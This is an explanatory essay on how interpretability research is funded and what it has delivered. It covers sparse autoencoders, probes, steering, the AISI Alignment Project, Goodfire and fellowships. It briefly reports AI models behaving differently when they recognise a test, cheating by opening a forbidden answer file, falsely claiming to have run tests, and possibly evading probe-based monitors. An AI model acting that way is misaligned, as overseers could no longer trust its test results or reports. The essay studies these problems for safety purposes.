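# Basic interpretability research and the demand for near-term safety results: funding, incentives and timelines

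## What is basic interpretability research, and what is it weighed against?

Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind today's artificial intelligence. Its most detailed branch, mechanistic interpretability, examines a network's weights and internal activations to explain its behaviour. The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

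Basic interpretability research aims to understand how neural networks compute, without the immediate goal of a deployable product or safety tool. Other researchers use the partial understanding that exists to find and fix faults in models that companies are training or selling now. Both groups draw on the same people, budgets and access to large models, and the balance between them has recently shifted. Google DeepMind's team announced a turn toward near-term safety work in December 2025, which Nanda (2025) described in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long pursued full understanding, but it now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

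Should research that aims only to understand neural networks be protected from the demand for quick safety results? The answer depends on what the researchers study and what else they could do with their time.

### Looking inside a trained network

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results on. A large language model has billions of weights, all set by a training procedure rather than chosen by engineers. The procedure compares the network's output with a target over an enormous body of text and adjusts every weight to reduce the error. After enough adjustments the network can write a working program, but no document explains how it does so.

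Anyone who has a neural network's file can read every weight and record every activation, meaning the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input. The difficulty is working out what the numbers mean. Somewhere in them is the information that a sentence is in French, and something in the later layers uses it, but the numbers carry no labels.

A single neuron, which is one number in one layer, is usually hard to interpret. Networks tend to "pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron", according to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the series in which Anthropic's interpretability team publishes. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts. For example, the whole list of activations might shift in one particular direction whenever the text is French, even though no single neuron tracks French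 by itself.

A network that represents concepts as directions can store more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, two neurons can store three concepts. The two activations define a point on a plane, and each concept is assigned an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present, the activations lie along its arrow. They score 1 against that arrow and −½ against each of the others, so a rule that ignores negative scores recovers the right concept. When two concepts occur together, each scores only ½. When all three occur together, the arrows cancel and the network loses the information. The scheme works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, but it makes both neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the Anthropic team's long-run hopes, Olah (2023) expected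 large models to have far more features than neurons for this reason, and named superposition as the obstacle his team most wanted to remove.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one attempt to remove it. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It approximates a list of activations h by f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a dictionary direction and each f is the strength of that feature. Training penalises both the gap between the sum and h and the total of the strengths, and the second penalty drives most of the strengths to zero. Anthropic's team used an SAE to extract features from a one-layer language model. Google DeepMind's team later cut back its work on SAEs after they disappointed on practical tasks.

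Researchers study features to learn what a network represents, and circuits to learn what it does with those representations. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions they gave it. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Features that respond to harm were interacting with a feature tied to refusal, and this interaction turned the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing that refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. The team asks readers to treat such results like remarks at a lab meeting, but the intervention supports their explanation, because suppressing the wrong feature should have changed little.

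A probe is one of two simpler tools that do not require anyone to understand a circuit. It is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. A company might run one on every conversation and flag those with high scores. Probes find information without showing how the model uses it. Olah gives the example of an image model with a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that layer will detect dog heads quite accurately, although the model doesn't form its own dog-head detector until a later layer.

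A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the manifesto of the Google DeepMind team, presents Anthropic's use of one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example to follow. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0% because the model recognised that it was being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make a model's test behaviour unrepresentative. When Anthropic subtracted a direction for "this is a test", the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede that the direction might itself carry some misaligned content, which would confound the result, but they doubt that it did.

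### Aim, payoff lag and choice of problem

People on both sides tend to contrast slow, curiosity-led work on understanding with quick work on tools that somebody else ordered. This contrast combines three separate properties: how long the work takes, who chooses it, and whether it aims at understanding or tools.

Interpretability projects aim either to understand something or to get something done. Ambitious interpretability goes furthest toward the first aim, trying to understand networks completely, or nearly so, by reverse-engineering their parts. Its potential benefit for safety is large. Olah hoped that a complete set of features might one day support claims such as "a model will never lie", which no amount of testing can establish, though he called the idea "vague" and "highly speculative". Pragmatic interpretability is Google DeepMind's name for work chosen for its relevance to safety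 and judged by results on concrete tasks. It can use any method, including reading a model's written reasoning if that works best. The concrete tasks are mostly proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models. Researchers choose them because success should indicate progress on a safety goal that they cannot yet test directly.

Pragmatic work can still aim at understanding. Nanda and colleagues approve of an experiment in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other groups, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. This is an objective test, with a clear pass mark, of whether anyone understood the model. The steering of Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, worked on the model's internals in order to control it, and the manifesto does not class it as interpretability.

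Payoff lag is the time between starting a piece of research and being able to use its result. It has sometimes been short for research aimed at understanding. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, recall a 2021 proposal that certain layers of a language model work like a lookup table, matching patterns and returning stored content. The proposal recommended no particular action, but by 2022 other researchers had used it to develop a method for editing a model's weights directly. In 2026 Anthropic's team introduced a technique for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers, in a paper about how models organise their thinking. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released an improved version by October of the same year. Because both cases are successes, they show that basic work can produce useful results within a year, but not how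 often it does.

Conversely, research with a wholly practical aim could take years to become useful. Some models may come to reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and a tool for detecting deception in them would have an obvious use. Nanda and colleagues think the problem is extremely important but hesitate to work on it because nobody knows what those models will look like.

Basic and applied research can also differ in who chooses the problem, the researcher or the funder (for a company team, the funder is the employer). Olah argued in 2023 that a field without settled foundations does best when researchers follow "their personal tastes", and that reasoning backward from safety goals would yield less. On that view, basic research goes with researchers choosing their own problems. But the Google DeepMind team says that it has a lot of autonomy and chose near-term work because it thought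 the work better. If that account is accurate, researchers' own choices can also lead to applied research. Funders, in turn, sometimes ask for foundational work. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) compiled *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long survey of what the field has yet to work out, on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

The properties matter separately because the usual complaints are about different ones. Someone who expects powerful AI within three years is worried about lag, and would not object to a study aimed purely at understanding if it finished within months. (Estimates of how long AI systems will take to reach a given level of capability are called timelines.) Someone who fears that funding goes only to work managers can already measure is worried about who chooses the research.

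### Two ways to spend a year

Suppose that three researchers have one year and must pick one of two projects.

They could try to explain every part of a tiny network. Sharkey and colleagues discuss one such network that does clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour dial makes 2. It can do this by representing each number as an angle and combining the angles through the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, so that the sum wraps round the dial automatically. Our three researchers take a somewhat harder task that nobody has explained. If they succeed, they can say what each weight contributes, predict the damage from deleting any part, and rebuild the network by hand. They will also have a method that may or may not work on a model a million times larger, but nothing a company can deploy. If they fail, they will have explained only part of the network. The unexplained part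 might show where current ideas are wrong, but at the end of the year the three may be unable to tell whether the approach is wrong or needs another year. Nanda and colleagues warn that even a successful team can spend its time on quirks found nowhere else, because tiny networks are so different from frontier models.

Or they could build a detector for one bad behaviour in a deployed model, such as a coding assistant sometimes claiming to have run tests it never ran. They would collect examples of honest and false claims, train a probe on the activations, and compare it with cheaper methods such as asking a second model to read the transcript. They can measure success directly. If 100 out of a million daily conversations contain the false claim, a probe that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations will produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. The team must do much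 better than that before anyone will want to use the detector. If they manage it, the company can run the detector the following week. They will have to rebuild it when the next model arrives, and they may never learn from it why the assistant makes false claims.

If the probe in the detector project performs worse than the second model, little is lost, and the result is fairly informative because it shows that people should use the second model. It would be worse if the detector failed but appeared to work. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that fires only when a model openly reasons that it should lie. It would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception altogether.

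A funder who judged both teams after twelve months would find the detector far easier to score, whatever the two projects were worth.

### A weak question and a strong one

Protected funding is money or staff time that is reserved for open-ended research and not withdrawn when the research fails to produce usable results quickly. The weak version of the question is whether some share of the field should have this protection, and the strong version is whether most of the field should.

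Almost nobody argues that the field should do no basic research. Nanda and colleagues disagree about how much curiosity-driven science the field needs, but agree that "some fraction of the field should take this approach". Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge its work by the actions it makes possible, but still call exploratory studies "imperative". In a 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a participant who thought current work was far from useful granted that it is hard to be confident a new field will fail. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, comes closest to arguing for none. It argues that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it, which is an objection to applied work as much as to basic research.

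So the dispute is over how large basic research's share should be, and nobody knows precisely what it is now. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), a survey of the field, estimated the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers in pragmatic interpretability, 100 to 200 in reverse engineering, and 50 to 100 in sparse coding, the line of work that includes SAEs. Sparse coding could count as basic or applied, since its researchers seek a principled breakdown of a model's activations and hope to use it to catch deception. Basic research has about 83% of these people if sparse coding is included and 56% if it isn't. The estimates are rough, some researchers appear under more than one heading, and Anthropic announced its change of priorities afterwards. Still, on either count, the strong form was close to describing where people in the field worked in 2025.

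A researcher can do basic work for years without protected funding, on grants that would end after one bad stretch. Nanda and colleagues also expect curiosity-driven science to attract more people than its value warrants, because researchers enjoy it. If they are right, a funder could want a quarter of the field to do basic research and still see no need to reserve money for it.

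## Who pays for interpretability research, and what do they ask for in return?

AI companies, philanthropies, governments and venture investors pay for interpretability research. Most of their published terms tie money to results that can be checked within months or a few years, and few offer protected funding. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the field's total funding or for how it divides between basic and applied work.

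*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes its author's search, over several weeks in spring 2026, for every organisation working on AI safety. The author established or estimated each one's headcount and annual spending for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, and left MATS to publish the results. These will cover AI safety as a whole, mostly from public information, just before what the author calls a flood of new funding. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that early successes with sparse autoencoders were followed by tens of millions of dollars in funding, but cites no source. One start-up, Goodfire, has raised more than $200 million since 2024.

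Even if AI companies and funders opened their accounts, the figures might not show how much money goes to basic interpretability research and how much to near-term safety work. A company pays one salary to a researcher who may spend the spring studying how a model represents numbers and the autumn building a detector. Funders also tend to sort grants by topic, and "interpretability" covers both kinds of work.

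### Company salaries

Anthropic and Google DeepMind fund their own interpretability teams, and neither publishes the team's budget. Their researchers get a salary, a lot of computing power and the company's own models to study. A permanent job ought to suit slow research because it has no end date, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers can keep working on the same subject. Anthropic's recent turn toward near-term work, for example, applies to people it already employed.

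AI companies also fund outside researchers and organizations. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, contributes to a British government fund called the Alignment Project, and runs a fellowship for new researchers. OpenAI contributes to the same fund and runs its own fellowship. These companies therefore partly fund some of the research that might serve as a check on them.

### Philanthropic grants

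Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a large philanthropic funder of AI safety research. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety work in 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million. Several of the areas were in interpretability. They included applied work on monitoring a model's activations for signs of misbehaviour, and toy models, which are small artificial networks that researchers build to study one phenomenon in isolation. Applicants had to address a problem from the funder's list. The list included basic problems, but Coefficient Giving did not reserve a stated share of the money for them.

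Schmidt Sciences, which commissioned the survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, also contributes to the Alignment Project. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife Wendy, appears among the investors in Goodfire's latest funding round. The family's money therefore reaches the field both as grants and as an investment in a company that has to find customers.

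### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies, and further backers added £12 million in February 2026. In the first round, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, over £27 million went to more than 60 projects, in awards of £50,000 to £1 million. The average was roughly £450,000 a project, though not necessarily in cash, because AISI combines money, computing credits and help from expert researchers in each award.

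AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research, explained the grant in a Department for Science, Innovation & Technology statement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. She said that no single organisation could solve the hardest problems alone, that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", and that the grant complements OpenAI's internal work. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI promised not to influence which projects AISI picks. The promise matters because AISI's rules let each funder in the coalition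 score applications by its own criteria. But the government announced OpenAI's contribution on the same day as the awards, so the promise would have mattered more in later rounds.

AISI judged proposals on five criteria, set out in its *How to apply*: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team and budget were likely to deliver. Actionability is the hardest of these for basic research to meet, because AISI wanted "clear, tangible outputs" that could contribute to applications, policy or safer systems, and told applicants to consider the needs of industry and regulators. Under feasibility, it also wanted "expected outcomes".

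The three researchers who hope to explain every part of a tiny network could meet AISI's criterion for innovation. They could also meet the one for relevance, since AISI accepts work that fills gaps in existing knowledge. They could set milestones, such as explaining half the network's weights by month six. But they cannot honestly say what they expect to find, or promise that their method will work on anything larger. To win a grant, they would have to give a plausible account of how it might eventually be used.

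AISI seems to accept such stories. One of its first grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which might make the outcome easier to predict. AISI funded this fairly fundamental research along with a plan to check whether better prediction gives developers any practical control. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks working with AISI staff on their "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to a benefit.

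AISI's payment terms are stricter than those of a grant paid in one sum. It pays monthly in arrears, after researchers submit a report against their milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. At the end it assesses whether they have met "all agreed outcomes". Payment depends on submitting the reports, and no published term stops payment because of a negative result. But a team that discovers in month three that it is asking the wrong question would have to renegotiate its milestones. Teams also need enough cash to work for a month before any money arrives, which is easier for a university than for an independent group. AISI sets the length of each grant case by case.

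AISI's announcement does not total the grants by area, so it doesn't show how much of the £27 million went to interpretability. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists interpretability among the call's eleven priority areas. An equal division would have given it about £2.5 million, but there is no reason to think AISI divided the money equally. None of the three projects AISI picked to illustrate the range is mainly about interpretability. One is the Stanford project, and another, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is on rules and incentives for AI systems. The third, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, aims to make a model's reasoning easier to inspect, but does so by having two components communicate in ordinary language.

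The call listed four groups of interpretability problems. Three started from a danger or a use: detecting lies, intervening inside a model to change what it does, and finding the situations in which a model would behave maliciously. The fourth, on methods for future models, left more room for basic research. For example, AISI suggested making SAEs more efficient to train and looking for features and circuits in chess programs that play better than any human. Such programs may use concepts that no person has, so researchers can use them to test whether today's methods could handle such concepts in a more general system.

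AISI promised a second round of grants for summer 2026, but it did not open as planned. By August, AISI said on its website that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Researchers who had missed the first deadline or planned to apply for a second grant had to look elsewhere for funding.

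AISI has also offered smaller grants through its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and pays £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI security. In *Grants*, AISI asked applicants to show "clear pathways to impact" and to propose research that would not happen without the money. The impact condition makes basic research harder to fund, but the other condition could help it, because basic research has fewer paying customers.

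### Government funding in the United States

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the British fund opened a week after the White House had called for similar funding. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme in interpretability, control and robustness under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. The plan's reason was that engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan also left room for basic work by recommending that the government prioritise "fundamental advancements" in interpretability in its research strategy. It did not specify an amount of funding for either recommendation.

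The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, has paid for shared equipment that interpretability researchers can use. In 2024 it gave $9 million to a group at Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric. Researchers send experiments to a shared cluster that runs a large open model, and they can read or change the model's activations as it runs. In August 2025 the NSF and the chipmaker Nvidia committed a combined $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, to build models whose training data anyone can examine. Most of this money will go toward building the models, but neither project requires its users to produce a safety tool, and both make it cheaper to investigate unusual questions.

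### Venture capital and the commercial motive

The Alignment Project also tried to attract investors. *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals* (2025) advertised $100,000 to $2 million for new companies in the area. Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024 by a former Google DeepMind interpretability researcher and two start-up executives, has raised far more. It raised $7 million in 2024 and $50 million in April 2025. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports a further $150 million round in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, that round was about four times the size of the Alignment Project.

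Investors put up this money because they expect customers to pay for interpretability. The simplest reason to pay is debugging. A company whose model keeps giving wrong answers can retrain it, which is expensive, or reword its instructions until the answers improve. Goodfire said in 2024 that its tools would reduce the need for both. It cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders had experienced at least one bad consequence of a model's unintended behaviour. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes Goodfire's platform, Ember, as a way to shape a model's behaviour precisely and improve its performance. The 2025 funding was for Ember and more research, in unstated proportions.

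Regulation could create another market. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans may have to show an auditor that the model did not rely on an applicant's ethnicity, and testing only the model's answers might not reveal that it had inferred ethnicity from other details. Scientific discovery is a third source of income. Goodfire already partners with the Arc Institute, a research organisation that trained a model called Evo 2 on DNA. Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu credits Goodfire's tools with extracting new biological concepts from the model.

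These customers want some of the same things as safety researchers, but they pay to fix faults they can notice. A law firm will notice a model that invents a legal citation once in a thousand answers, and will pay to stop it. Customers have no reason to complain about a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test but would behave badly in some rare situation that has not yet come up. A biologist also doesn't need to worry that a DNA model is trying to mislead her. A company that follows demand could therefore become very good at finding concepts in cooperative models but learn little about deceptive ones.

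Goodfire's recent work on cheating falls between the two. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth describes a training method that the company published in November 2026. Developers normally reward a model for a correct result, however it got there. Goodfire gave models a series of maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training taught them to open the file almost every time. Goodfire's method uses a probe to recognise cheating from the model's activations and penalises it during training, and the company says this sharply reduces the cheating. Customers and safety researchers should both welcome that. A customer would be satisfied once the cheating had stopped, but a safety researcher would also need to know whether the model had learned to cheat in a way the probe cannot detect. AISI raised the same worry about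 lie detectors in its call for proposals. A company could easily leave that question unanswered if its product was selling.

Safety can also motivate investors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his company's stake in Goodfire by calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning opaque networks into systems that people can understand and steer. Venture money has paid for research with no obvious product, too. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports on an October 2026 essay by Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata, who argues that individual neurons are much easier to interpret than most of the field believes. In 2023, at OpenAI, he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% of them have one main meaning. Nanda doubts that anyone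 can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

Cammarata was doing basic research, whether or not he is right. He spent "many months" studying neurons and circuits, according to the passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. So a company with commercial investors gave a researcher the kind of time that advocates of protected funding want. But no published obligation required it to, and its managers could move him to Ember next year.

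### What outside researchers cannot study

Interpretability researchers need access to models as well as money. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. The API does not give researchers the activations they need to train a probe or an SAE, or the weights they usually also need to trace a circuit. Outside researchers could not have run Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the company's help.

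The companies' programmes for outsiders mostly leave this barrier in place. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives its safety fellows API credits but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and public APIs. AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to prospective staff, but lists only computing, API credits, money and advice as help for grant-holders.

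Open models remove part of the problem because anyone can download them and look inside, but their developers often keep the training data private. A researcher who finds a feature that responds to flattery can describe it, but without the training data she can only guess where it came from. If she had the data, she could look for the documents that produced the feature, remove them, retrain a small version of the model and see whether the feature still appears.

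Computing is another cost. Harvard's Kempner Institute runs one of the largest academic AI clusters in the world, and in 2026 it offered Harvard faculty up to 64 of its processors for up to 30 days, a scale it describes as "otherwise unavailable to faculty". The full allocation is about 46,000 processor-hours, which would cost around $115,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. That is generous for a university laboratory but trivial for an AI company. It might be enough for a study of features in a medium-sized model, but hardly for a series of training runs on a large one.

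These limits push outside researchers toward small networks and open models. That suits much basic research, since someone studying how networks store concepts can often start with a small one, but it suits near-term safety work less well, because many of the urgent questions concern a particular company's newest model. An outside applicant who must promise a real-world application can study an open model and argue that the result will carry over to private ones, or study a private model's answers without looking inside it. Businesses use open models, so a detector for one has practical value even if the result doesn't carry over. But funders who want safety results for the most advanced systems are asking outsiders for the work they are least able to do.

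Even Goodfire has so far tested its method against cheating only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. Thomas Fel, a co-author of the paper, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the method work better. Testing that will require much larger models, and in 2025 the company said it would seek partnerships with the developers who have them.

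### Training new researchers

Many people enter the field through fellowships, so the terms of fellowships influence which skills the next generation learns. Pranjal Garg, who had been applying for research jobs in AI safety, counted what fellowships offer in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026). He took projects and mentors' descriptions from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes. He treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what newcomers should learn.

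A count like this measures what mentors advertise, not which projects people finish. It gives a project for one part-time student the same weight as one for a full-time team, and it leaves out the fellowships that AI companies run themselves. Most importantly for the dispute over basic research, a theme such as mechanistic interpretability covers both explaining a tiny network and building a probe for a deployed model. Garg's themes can therefore show how many mentors want help with interpretability, but not how many want to study networks purely to understand them.

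A fellowship's length and required output show what its funder expects and how soon. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and includes mechanistic interpretability among its subjects. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* gives the US stipend as $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, so Anthropic spends roughly $125,000 on each fellow, excluding mentors' time. The company wants fellows to finish with publishable research or a practical technical output, and more than 80% of earlier fellows produced a paper or other public work.

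OpenAI's fellowship runs for just under five months, from September 2026 to February 2027. Each fellow must produce something substantial, "such as a paper, benchmark, or dataset". The fellowship's priority areas include evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. They don't include interpretability, although some interpretability work might fit under those headings.

Neither company rules out basic research, since a paper can report it. But a newcomer with four months needs a question that will yield something presentable in that time, and will probably want a paper to show the next employer. The tiny network that three experienced researchers might fail to explain in a year would be a poor choice, so a sensible fellow would study one small piece of it or build the probe.

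## What has interpretability research delivered for the safety of deployed models?

Funders who ask for safety results within months assume that interpretability research can produce them, and it has produced some. Simple probes can detect harmful requests with little compute, and one audit gave Anthropic a reason to trust its own safety tests less. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method in which the field had invested heavily, have been the largest disappointment.

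A company has no reason to look inside a model if it can get the same answer by asking the model or reading what it writes. An interpretability tool is therefore useful only if it beats the easiest method that does the same job, or catches something that method misses.

### Sparse autoencoders and unfamiliar requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful user requests, which any AI company would want to do. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests. An ordinary probe uses thousands of activations and can learn coincidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few features that people can interpret should be less likely to do that.

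The team took about 4,000 training prompts from two public collections, one harmful and one harmless, and ran them through Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks, instructions that trick a model into complying, such as a request to play a character. They made other prompts harmless without removing the alarming text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless wrappers that the probes had not been trained on.

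The ordinary probe had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

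An SAE's sum of features never matches the original activations exactly, and here the missing part included information that helps a detector generalise. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's sum instead of the original activations, the probe's score dropped by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. One feature separated the two collections very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team corrected this, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used simpler methods to find similar faults. They also added SAE probes to a pool of ordinary detectors and got no consistent improvement. The two studies share two authors, so they are not entirely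 independent. Smith and colleagues cite a third group, at the testing organisation Apollo Research, which also found that ordinary probes beat SAEs at detecting deception.

A few results do favor SAEs. Anthropic researchers found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites another study in which SAEs were better at spotting personal information, though not when all the text was in English.

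Marks, an Anthropic researcher, thinks the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong claim. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a rule built from a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, and harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. This is a fair objection to judging SAEs as a whole by this result, and Smith and colleagues admit they are no longer sure an ideal SAE should have won. They also say they cut back their SAE research because of the number of other attempts that had failed, and would not have done so because of this experiment alone. The objection makes little difference to a company that needs a detector, however, since the ordinary probe is cheaper and works better.

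### AxBench

Researchers had also hoped to control models with SAEs. If an SAE has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, adding that feature's direction to the model's activations should make the model write about the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with simpler methods on 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. It tested most of the methods on both steering, which means getting a concept into the model's answers, and detecting the concept in text.

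For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Wu and colleagues combined the three ratings with the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c). An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but a 0 on any rating makes the combined score 0, so a method gains nothing by making a model repeat "bridge" endlessly.

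| Method | Detection (AUROC, 0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

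Telling the model to include the concept worked best for steering, by a wide margin. Difference in means, the simplest way to find a direction, also beat SAEs on both tasks. It subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

The detection results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically generated labels for SAE features, and many of those labels are shallow or wrong. When they used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a program that merely counted words scored 0.914, so detection in this benchmark required little understanding.

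Better detection did not lead to better steering. The feature that was best at detecting a concept was slightly worse at steering than the original feature, and the linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A direction can track a concept even if the model does not use that direction to act on it, so anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour has to test the change directly.

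The simpler methods require researchers to specify the concept in advance. For a known concept, a language model can write the 144 training examples for under one cent at the prices Wu and colleagues give. An SAE is trained without labels, so it might reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, but AxBench did not test this.

### What later work has changed

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They replaced the automatic feature labels with the tags that people put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. If a feature was active mostly on posts tagged "baseball", they labelled it "baseball". They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, SAEs nearly matched AxBench's reference result for LoRA but still steered less well than prompting.

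This corrects AxBench, but it has two limitations. The method now requires human labels, so it loses much of what made SAEs attractive. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, after filtering out features that seemed unlikely to steer. Their result shows that some features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for whatever concept a company needs.

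*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether SAEs find the right features. Because nobody knows the true features of a real model, it uses artificial data whose features are known. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features but still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

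Anthropic has kept working on SAEs. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) worked on a problem that AxBench had exposed, which is that people can't tell from a feature's label whether it will steer the model. In June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson, in the team's *Circuits Updates*, still called SAEs a valuable tool and described a new variety. Google DeepMind's team also still uses SAEs to explore a model when the researchers don't know what to look for. For example, it found features that become active when a model recognises a person or thing it knows facts about. Steering with these features made the model invent answers about unknown people, or say "I don't know" to easy questions.

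### Plain probes as monitors

The ordinary probe was meant only as a baseline in the DeepMind experiment, but it may be the experiment's most useful result. A probe multiplies each activation by a stored number and adds up the results. For a model like Gemma 2 9B, this takes a few thousand multiplications per word or word fragment, compared with roughly nine billion for running the model itself. Having a second model read every conversation could easily cost as much as producing the conversations. A company can run a probe on everything and send only the flagged conversations to a second model. If the probe flags 1% of conversations, the second model costs about 99% less than if it read them all.

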